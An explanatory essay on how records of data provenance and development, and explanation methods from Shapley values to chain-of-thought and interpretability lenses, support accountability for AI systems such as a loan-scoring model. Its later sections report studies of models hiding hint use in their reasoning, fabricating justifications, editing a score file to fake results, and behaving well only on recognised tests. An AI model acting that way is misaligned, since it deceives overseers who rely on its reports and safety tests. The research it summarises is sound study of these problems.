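# What documentation of data provenance and development can contribute to accountability for AI systems

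## What accountability requires and which records exist

Most AI systems today are software whose behaviour comes more from data than from rules a programmer wrote. Their makers gather examples, train a mathematical model by adjusting it until it reproduces patterns in those examples, and build the result into a product. In doing so they produce, or could produce, many records, including data licences, instructions to the people who labelled the data, training settings, test results, approvals, and logs of what the system did in use. Legislators and researchers have pressed for more of these records, mostly citing accountability. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires those responsible for high-risk systems to keep records of development and build in automatic logging, as Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues note in *Accountability Capture* (2025).

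A hypothetical loan refusal illustrates how far such records help people hold a company to account. A lender that accepts applications online buys credit histories from a credit bureau, licenses a scoring model from a software vendor, adjusts the model on its own past loans, and rejects any applicant who scores below a cut-off. The vendor is usually called the provider, the organisation that develops or supplies the AI system, and the lender is called the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The lender rejects an applicant who has a steady job.

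### Accountability as a relation

Much of the research on algorithms uses a definition of accountability from the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. It is narrower than the everyday political sense, in which "accountable" means little more than trustworthy or well run. His 2007 paper on the institutions of the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a regulator, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

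The definition excludes a company that publishes a statement only when it chooses to, because the company has no obligation to do so. It also excludes a report addressed to the public at large, which has no specific forum, so Bovens holds that transparency alone does not amount to accountability. Scholars disagree about the last part of the definition, the possibility of consequences, and some would call a relation accountable once a forum has heard and judged the account. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress, and because the penalty may come from somebody other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

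*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, applies the same relation to AI and adds the standards against which the forum judges. In this framework, the relation exists only when actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all present.

If the lender has a complete file on its model, showing where the data came from, which version ran and who approved it, the lender can use the file to explain itself and a banking regulator can use it to ask better questions. But the file does not oblige the lender to show it to anyone, settle what rate of wrongful refusals is too high, or give anyone the power to impose a fine. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists the work involved as establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards and building the capacity to sanction. Records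 help most with establishing facts and less with assigning causality. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) acknowledges that even a complete trail of events establishes their order without establishing that one caused another. In the paper's example, a bank whose chatbot steered a customer to an unsuitable mortgage must still interview its staff to find out why.

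Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that nobody can contest a rule or an input that nobody wrote down, but adds that a good record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses Bovens's definition of accountability to analyse 43 real disputes over AI. It sorts the challenged institutions' replies into six kinds, including denying responsibility, playing down the harm, avoiding scrutiny and making concessions to gain time. In one case, European regulators fined Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, under data protection law. The company did not comply, and it had no establishment or assets in the EU for the regulators to reach. The regulators, acting as the forum, had already reached a judgement, so better documentation would not have changed the outcome. The 43 cases are well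 documented and mostly prominent, so they illustrate how accountability fails but not how often.

### How a system comes about, and what each stage can leave behind

Work on the lender's model starts before any data arrive, when somebody decides to use a model in lending and chooses what it should predict. A model that predicts whether applicants will miss three payments within two years will turn down different people from one that predicts whether they will be profitable. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call this first stage commissioning, and it is followed by model building, decision-making and later investigation.

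Staff next collect past applications and repayment histories, then clean them by removing duplicates, correcting errors and deciding what to do about gaps. They also label each example with the answer the model should learn to give, which here is whether the borrower repaid. Applicants whom the lender turned away never had a loan to repay, so someone must either leave them out or guess whether they would have repaid. This choice shapes the model but isn't visible in the finished product.

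During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between its predictions and the labels. Staff then test the model on loans they held back from training, ideally counting errors separately for different groups of applicants. Someone approves the release and sets the cut-off. Once in use, the model scores new applicants, and the lender or vendor occasionally changes the model.

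Ojewale and colleagues list the records that could be produced for a language model at each stage, and most of the list also applies to a scoring model. It includes datasheets, which are structured documents on a dataset's purpose, origin and limits, and model cards, which do the same for a model.

| Stage | Records it can leave | Likely holder in the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Business case, definition of the target, risk assessment | Lender |
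| Collecting data | Source and date of each dataset, contracts, licences, terms of use | Credit bureau and vendor; lender for its own loans |
| Cleaning and labelling | Scripts, rules for exclusions, instructions to labellers, datasheet | Whoever did the work, often a contractor |
| Training | Versions of code and data, settings, the resulting model file | Vendor; lender for its own adjustments |
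| Testing | Test data, error rates by group, known limits, model card | Vendor and lender, each for its own tests |
| Release | Approval, name of the approver, conditions, exceptions, cut-off | Lender |
| Operation | Inputs, scores and model version for each decision; changes; complaints | Lender; also the vendor if it hosts the model |

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records *from* a system, such as logs of what it did, and records *about* it, such as risk assessments, specifications and training manuals. Much of the second kind describes what should happen, so an investigator who has only the lender's approval policy does not know whether anyone followed it.

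In practice, organisations' records are less complete than those in the table. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners in 21 countries. About 87% reported that their organisation records information about its system automatically, and 47% that it also keeps some records by hand. The most common purpose, named by 74%, was to monitor or improve the system's performance, so engineers were the main readers. In optional free-text answers about what their organisation recorded while building the system, 13 people mentioned operation and use, nine mentioned design, and one mentioned data sources. Because the question was optional, these counts are too low, and the other 99 may well keep some records about their data, but provenance is evidently not what comes to mind first. Records can also be falsified. One respondent described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their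 targets and changed it back after the audit.

Concealment explains only some of the gaps in the records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh describe "unwitting opacity", which occurs when the people who design and run a system do not think to record its organisational side. Even when the information exists, Ojewale and colleagues find it scattered across experiment-tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

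### Transparency, explainability, provenance, traceability

People who call for "transparent AI" may want any of four different things.

Transparency means making information about a system available to people outside the team that built it. The lender becomes more transparent by publishing a description of its model, even if the description is poor. Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for a system's outputs. For example, the applicant might learn that a high ratio of debt to income lowered the score. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who collected it, on what terms, and what anyone did to it afterwards. The web standards body W3C maintains a common vocabulary for such records, called PROV. Traceability is the ability to follow links from a result back to the data, decisions and people behind it, and forward again. It lets the lender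 start from one refusal in March and find the model version, the dataset and the manager who signed the release.

A system can have one of these without the others. Anyone can fully understand a simple table that assigns points for income and years at one address, but nobody may remember which borrowers' data the points were based on. A lender may be able to trace everything internally and show none of it to outsiders. The vendor could publish all its code and still have no record of how it obtained its data.

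The field uses the term "explanation" loosely, as the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) acknowledges. That briefing counts the quality and provenance of data as part of explaining a system, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson distinguishes several kinds of explanation. The broad usage makes sense because a reason based on bad data is a poor reason. But a method that computes which inputs changed a score cannot show where the training data came from, so someone who needs to know that has to find a record.

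Justifiability is a further property beyond traceability. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, asks whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step people took, and points out that only this test can give a negative answer. The lender might flawlessly trace a refusal to a model that had failed its fairness tests.

Traceability is also hard to achieve. Azarang reviewed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI models, and found none that by default records a verifiable fingerprint of the whole configuration in use, meaning the model version together with its instructions, tools and settings. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents assign version numbers, but the pointers to those versions can be redirected. This gap matters a good deal for an assistant built on a language model, but less where the parts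 of the configuration cannot change independently of the code, as may be the case for a plain scoring model.

### What the applicant, the regulator and the court would ask

Bovens notes that different forums want different information and apply different criteria, and he calls the resulting burden on the actor the problem of many eyes. The lender faces at least three such forums.

A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused, whether it had the right facts, what would change the outcome, and who can reverse it. Banks in the United States must explain a loan refusal whether or not they use machine learning, according to *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on engineering AI products. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems a right to learn what role the system played and the main elements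 of the decision. Few applicants would ask for the training settings, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh doubt that most people want to study a model's inner workings at all. They also think it unfair to expect the people affected to investigate decisions themselves.

A regulator examines the pattern of refusals rather than a single one. It asks whether refusals fall more heavily on women or on one district, whether the lender had the right to use the data, who tested the model, what they found and did about it, and whether the model has changed since. Regulators opened this kind of inquiry into Apple Card after customers complained that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. Answering these questions requires test results, data records and approvals, and an explanation of one applicant's score would be almost no help.

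A court works backwards from one event, such as a lender's refusal of an application. It needs to establish which version of the model scored the application that day, on what ground the lender refused it, whether the lender broke a legal duty, whether the breach caused the loss, and whether the evidence can be trusted. It also matters a great deal when the reasons were recorded. American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons that it offers later. Private lenders are not under that rule, but the same concern applies to them. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell an accurate account written after the complaint from a rationalisation, so he wants whoever takes the decision to make the record at the same time.

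Giving every forum the entire archive would not solve this. Too much material, or material in the wrong form, can hide the relevant page as effectively as withholding it, and some organisations hide it this way on purpose.

### When several organisations build one system

The lender has been "the actor" so far, but at least three companies contributed to the refusal, and it may be unclear which of them should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to her analysis and argues that systems built from data make it even harder to settle who is accountable, for what and to whom. A forum can treat a single organisation as one actor and leave individual blame to be sorted out later, but this does not work when the contributors are separate companies.

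*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in a chain of suppliers beyond which a participant cannot see. The lender knows its vendor, and perhaps the vendor's cloud host, but probably not who labelled the vendor's data. The vendor may not know that the lender uses the score for student loans. The chains are large. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 developers of large models and used public documents to identify about 9,700 connected organisations. The map omits private deals, which are often the contracts an investigator would most want to read.

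*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may not know of a risk that came from a supplier. The supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may be unaware of it, or the risk may not exist until the components are combined. The third is the hardest for any system of records to capture. For example, a vendor's model might perform evenly across groups on national data, and a lender's cut-off might be reasonable by itself, but in the lender's region the two together could reject most applicants who are recent immigrants. Each company's records would be accurate, but neither set would show the fault. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in AI hiring tools, where every party can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates.

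An update to a base model can also carry new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge. The deployer then blames the update, and the supplier blames the integration. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. With language models, each company in the chain can add its own system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only its own.

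Legal systems usually hold one party responsible. The company that assembles a product is generally liable for all of it, as a carmaker is for defective tyres. EU law spreads responsibility somewhat further. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider, and that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. A lender that retrains its vendor's model could therefore take on a provider's duties.

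This at least gives the applicant someone to pursue. Cobbe and colleagues, writing when the AI Act was still a proposal, objected that such a rule can place duties about training and testing on a company that did neither and cannot inspect either, while the company that did the work escapes those duties. They feared that some deployers would pretend to comply. A deployer could demand the missing records as a condition of purchase. A large bank might get them, but a small lender facing a take-it-or-leave-it contract probably would not. A vendor that cannot see who will eventually rely on its model also does not know which forum may one day call on it, so it has little basis for deciding which records to keep.

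## How explanations of model decisions work and what they leave out

If a rejected applicant complains, a lender that kept few records can still offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. With the model and the application, the lender can run software that estimates which inputs mattered to the score. Nobody has to plan for this while building the system, but the lender does need the version of the model that scored the application, since a later version may score it differently.

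In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why a system refused an applicant credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that people easily confuse. Post-hoc methods address only the first. A model can predict repayment well from a factor that merely correlates with the real cause, and a correct explanation of the model's decision will then identify that factor, not the cause.

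### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for its share of a model's output. The best-known version comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn a sum together should divide it when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. When his method is applied to a model, the features are the players and the output is the sum.

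Suppose the lender's model uses two features, income and postcode, and gives higher scores to applicants who are more likely to repay. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.75, and this applicant scored 0.70. To measure income's contribution, the software needs the score the model would have given without it. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so the software fills the gap with incomes from a reference group of other applicants and averages the resulting scores. Repeating this for every combination of included and missing features gives four scores, which are invented here to keep the arithmetic short.

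| What the model receives about this applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Postcode only | 0.50 |
| Income and postcode | 0.70 |

Income raises the score by 0.10 (from 0.20 to 0.30) if it is added first, and by 0.20 (from 0.50 to 0.70) if it is added after postcode. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so income's is 0.15. Postcode adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.50, the total increase from 0.20 to 0.70.

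For any number of features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, s is the number of features in that set, and v(S) is the average score when the model receives only the features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is a weight, the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are one half.

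Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, a feature that never changes the result gets zero, two features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. This uniqueness is much of the method's appeal, but the proof does not cover the choices a developer makes before applying the formula.

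One of those choices is the reference group. If the lender fills gaps with data from approved applicants instead of all applicants, the starting score of 0.20 changes, and so do the shares. The choice also explains how both features in the example could raise the score and the lender could still refuse the loan. The attribution compares the applicant with the reference group, whereas the lender compared the applicant's score with the cut-off of 0.75. Filling gaps can also produce combinations of features that rarely occur, such as a pensioner with a student's income history, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

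The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features has just over a million. Because using every set would take too much computation, SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, usually estimates those values, often from a random sample of sets. Martens and colleagues point out that two such runs on the same model and applicant can produce different lists of important features.

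Even an exact calculation covers only part of what a regulator would want to know. It shows that postcode raised this applicant's score by more than twice as much as income did, which matters because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. But it doesn't show how the pattern entered the training data. Perhaps borrowers in that district did repay more often. Perhaps the lender used to offer them better terms, which made repayment easier, or a contractor lost a file of defaults from the district while cleaning the data. The software would compute 0.35 in every case, because it works from the finished model.

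### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision, rather than dividing credit among them. The software tries altered versions of the applicant's data and, among those that score at least 0.75, reports the one closest to the original. For this applicant, it might find that an extra $200 of monthly income would have been enough.

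For someone who wants the loan, a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have led to approval, is more useful than a list of each feature's contribution. Martens and colleagues contrast it with a SHAP explanation that gives a rejected applicant the hundred most important features, when a modest rise in income would have secured approval. The counterfactual is also easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and see whether the score clears the cut-off.

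To define "closest", somebody has to decide whether $200 of income is a bigger change than one more year in the same job, and different answers produce different explanations. Several explanations are usually true at once. The same applicant might have passed with a smaller loan, or with the same income in another postcode. Developers can tell the software to ignore changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, but then an applicant rejected because of age will not learn that from the explanation.

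A counterfactual also describes a change to the model's inputs, which may differ from a change in someone's life. For example, an applicant who earns more by changing employers will also have less time in the job, which the model may penalise. The extra $200 may also no longer be enough if the lender retrains the model or raises the cut-off before the applicant returns.

Lenders have a commercial reason to avoid giving precise counterfactuals, which can reveal thresholds they regard as proprietary. More generally, Martens and colleagues warn that a provider can make explanations misleading.

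### Heat maps and the randomisation tests

An attribution for a photograph has a number for each pixel, so software displays it as a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's score and x is the image. Given a chest X-ray and a model's score for pneumonia, the software computes, for each pixel, how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel accordingly.

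Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and researchers have devised several ways to clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, which produces crisp outlines. GradCAM uses the last of the network's convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and produces a coarser patch.

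Developers often chose among saliency map methods by eye, and crisp outlines look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces contours without a trained model. They devised two tests of whether the maps depended on what a network had learned.

In the first test, the researchers took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, and replaced its weights (the numbers it had learned) with random ones. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until no learned weights remained, redrawing the heat maps as they went. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with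 GradCAM, did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation between its old and new maps, taking account of positive and negative values, fell to zero almost immediately. But a bird in one photograph remained recognisable in the map after several rounds of randomisation, so a person judging by eye would have missed the change.

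In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training so that they no longer had any real relation to the images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers make a comparison with medicine, where an explanation that stayed the same after diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random would never have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

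*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of the 2018 tests depends on the task. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so the correct region was known in advance. On these images, both plain and Guided Backpropagation produced maps that picked out the correct object and differed from the maps of a random network. When an image contains a single object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. The objection weakens the 2018 tests as a ranking of methods, but not their more basic finding that a plausible map is poor evidence about a model.

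Developers still run the first test on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did with its own. But the problem is not limited to heat maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar failures in AI, where even methods that test causes by intervening in a network have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against a rival hypothesis.

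### Different explanations of the same decision

Methods that pass such tests can still contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation software at work, and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

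The researchers measured how often this happens by applying six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. Four of the methods use gradients. The other two are KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which varies an input slightly, observes how the score changes and fits a linear formula to the results. One dataset held criminal-justice records of 4,937 defendants, another held details of 1,000 German loan applicants, a third held news articles and the fourth held photographs.

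For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which had 20 features, compared with seven in the defendants' records. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both worked with large patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

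Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The study was small and half its participants were academics, but nobody had an established procedure for choosing between them.

Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things and can each be right. Suppose the lender's model stops raising the score once income reaches $5,000 a month. For an applicant who earns $6,000, the gradient for income is zero, since a slightly different income would not change the score. The Shapley value for income may still be large, since the applicant earns far more than the reference group. Lenders that send a letter listing "the main factors" in a decision rarely state which method they used,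 so they should at least keep a record of the method, its settings and the reference group.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, which would leave staff with fewer conflicting explanations to choose between. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out a more basic problem in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Only the model itself, with all its weights, is a complete description of a large neural network. If a short explanation captured everything, the developer could replace the network with it. Every usable explanation therefore omits some information about the model, and the explanation method determines which information is omitted.

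### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Language models seem to offer a way round this, because they can produce text about their own answers. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the lender used one to review applications and recommend decisions, the chain of thought would look much like a loan officer's notes, and the lender could file it with the decision. Its value as evidence depends on whether the steps reflect what led to the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

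*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a paper published in April 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influenced their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A or a line of false metadata containing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity did not explain the omissions.

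In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often contained a fabricated argument for the wrong answer. A loan officer reading such an explanation would find a coherent case for refusing a loan, but not the factor that led the model to refuse it.

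The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on R1 and found that the model acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier figure. The paper suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, changes to the model or a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even so, about a quarter of the influenced answers did not mention the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without the extra reasoning step.

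METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks these experiments set a stricter standard than most safety work needs. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, it compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks too long or complicated to do without notes. On such tasks the notes contain some of the actual reasoning, so a reader can learn a lot from them even if they omit something. Anthropic concedes a similar point, since its quiz questions were easy enough to answer without written steps. The argument works well for a long programming task but less well for the loan recommendation, which a capable model could probably reach from the application form in one step, without needing the written reasons.

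Training can weaken the link further. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training on the written reasoning raised the share of illegitimate shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4%. Leading providers also show customers only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so the lender's file might contain a summary of a text that was itself incomplete.

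### Reading the network's internal activity

Researchers can also ignore the text and examine the network that produced it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens. Researchers use it to find, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They can then look for those patterns while the model processes a text and list the corresponding words, many of which never appear in the output.

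A list of words could be a by-product of processing that happens elsewhere, so the researchers intervened. They gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". This is stronger evidence than a heat map provides, because it shows that changing the supposed cause changes the result.

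The lens has already been useful in audits. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file containing the score. While the model wrote the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, an earlier model declined an opportunity to blackmail an executive, while the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with recognising a test, the model sometimes attempted blackmail. A record that a model passed a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaved well partly because it had recognised the test.

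The lens can identify a concept only if a single token (a word or piece of a word) expresses it, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. Anthropic describes the method as approximate and does not know what determines which concepts appear in those patterns.

Experts disagree about how much further such methods can go. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Improved designs raised the share of easily interpreted neurons from almost none, in the last layer of an older image network, to between 99% and 100%. If the hypothesis holds up, it removes a major obstacle, but knowing what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain a decision involving thousands of them.

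Two of the largest research teams have adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems, and Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers the work urgent partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Written reasoning is therefore becoming less informative, and other methods still explain model decisions only in part.

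Another limit is that these methods require the model's weights. A lender that rents a language model over the internet does not have them, so it would depend on the provider to examine the model and report the result honestly. Tracing a pattern back to the training examples behind it requires different techniques.

### Questions that these methods answer well

Explanation methods are most useful when someone can check their results against something else, as in debugging. Suppose a data scientist at the lender computes Shapley values for a few thousand rejected applicants and sees that long service in a job is lowering scores. This makes no sense, so she checks the underlying data and discovers that one branch recorded service in months and the others in years. She corrects the entries, retrains the model and measures whether its errors fall. She only needed the explanation to help her find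 the problem, so it hardly matters whether the Shapley values were exact or whether LIME would have ranked the features differently. Martens and colleagues list this kind of work, including correcting faulty reasoning and improving training data, among the main purposes of explanations.

People can also test the answer to the applicant's question about what would have changed the result. The lender can enter the higher income into the model that made the decision and confirm that the score reaches 0.75. If the lender keeps that version of the model, an ombudsman can repeat the test a year later.

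A regulator can ask the same question on a larger scale by taking 10,000 past applications, changing only the postcode in each, running them through the model again and counting how many refusals become approvals. The count directly measures how much the model's decisions depend on postcode when everything else stays the same, and the regulator does not have to choose between rival attribution methods.

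## Common misconceptions about explainable AI

Regulators can learn a good deal about a model without looking inside it. For example, a regulator can change the postcode in 10,000 old loan applications and count how many refusals the model reverses. Yet many people who argue about explainable AI, whether they support or oppose regulation, assume that accountability depends on seeing inside the model. Some opponents conclude that neural networks cannot be regulated. Some supporters expect a clear view of the model to improve people's judgement, or even to show that a decision was right.

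### Accountability without understanding every weight

At a 2019 conference in Tallinn, the physicist Steve Hsu argued that a neural network can't be deeply explained because nobody knows what every weight in it does. If accountability required that kind of explanation, a lender could avoid being held accountable by buying a large enough network. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who recounts Hsu's argument in her blog post *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, recalls that engineers at Microsoft made a similar argument against regulating AI until around 2017.

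Bryson argues that an account of every weight would be useless even if somebody could produce it. She lists five other kinds of explanation that are useful and that companies can already provide.

| Kind of explanation | What it could be in the lender's case | Which systems should have it, in Bryson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Human actions behind the product | Who commissioned the model, tested it and approved the cut-off | All commercial AI |
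| Effects of changing the inputs | The score after someone enters a higher income | Probably all AI that deals with people who did not build it |
| Logs of inputs and decisions | The data and score for one refusal | Probably all AI that affects decisions about such people |
| Parts that people can read | A points table or a decision tree | Left to the vendor |
| A simpler model fitted to an opaque one | A small decision tree that imitates a network | Left to the vendor |
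| The role of every weight | Nothing that anyone could use | None |

She is willing to leave two of these to vendors only if the law holds them responsible for what their products do. Vendors can then decide how much understanding they need.

Bryson's best-known argument is a comparison with banking. An auditor examines a bank's accounts and doesn't need a map of the synapses in its employees' brains. Questioning an employee in court would reveal little more about those synapses. The employee would give their own theory of why they acted as they did, which Bryson likens to a simple model fitted to an opaque one.

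Lawyers have long worked with explanations of this limited kind. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) examines when American law requires people to explain their decisions, and finds that the explanation usually has to show whether and how particular facts affected the outcome. A court may ask what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. Doshi-Velez and Kortz expect that investigators can generally answer all of these questions about an opaque model by varying its inputs, though doing so is sometimes onerous. In some cases the law requires no explanation. Under strict product liability, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design.

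The comparison with a bank makes AI companies look easier to audit than they are. A bank's accounts are informative because accountants prepare them to fixed standards and outside auditors check them. AI companies have much more freedom to decide what to record and in what form. The EU's planned technical standards for high-risk AI systems are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the delay as one reason for postponing the rules that the standards were meant to support. Until such standards exist, two lenders can each produce orderly documentation of their models that no regulator could compare.

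Documentation that describes a whole AI system may not tell a rejected borrower why they were rejected. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes between process-based and outcome-based explanations in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular result in everyday language. The guidance names six subjects that an explanation can cover (rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact), and most of them can be explained in both ways. For data, a lender would give a process-based explanation by describing how it chose and checked its training data, and an outcome-based one by listing the facts about the applicant that went into the score.

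Accounts in Bryson's sense are process-based. The applicant also needs an outcome-based explanation, which has to come from logs or from changing the inputs. Bryson recommends both, so the objection defeats her comparison with a bank but not her full list of recommendations.

Tests that don't examine a network's internals cover only the situations that testers think of, and the model may behave differently in others. Anthropic's researchers examined activity inside one of the company's models and found that it had behaved well in a safety test partly because it recognised the test. The company's project files would not have revealed this. However, the researchers only needed to identify a few relevant patterns, which is far less than explaining every weight.

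### The accuracy of readable models

Developers often assume that a model people can understand must be less accurate than one they cannot. Doshi-Velez and Kortz list this among the common worries about requiring explanations. The assumption has some mathematical basis, because the best model people can understand cannot fit the training data better than the best model of any kind. But this does not show how big the difference is, or whether it persists on new data.

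The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple and complex methods often perform about equally on well-prepared data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of previous convictions. Her paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, deals mainly with data of this kind.

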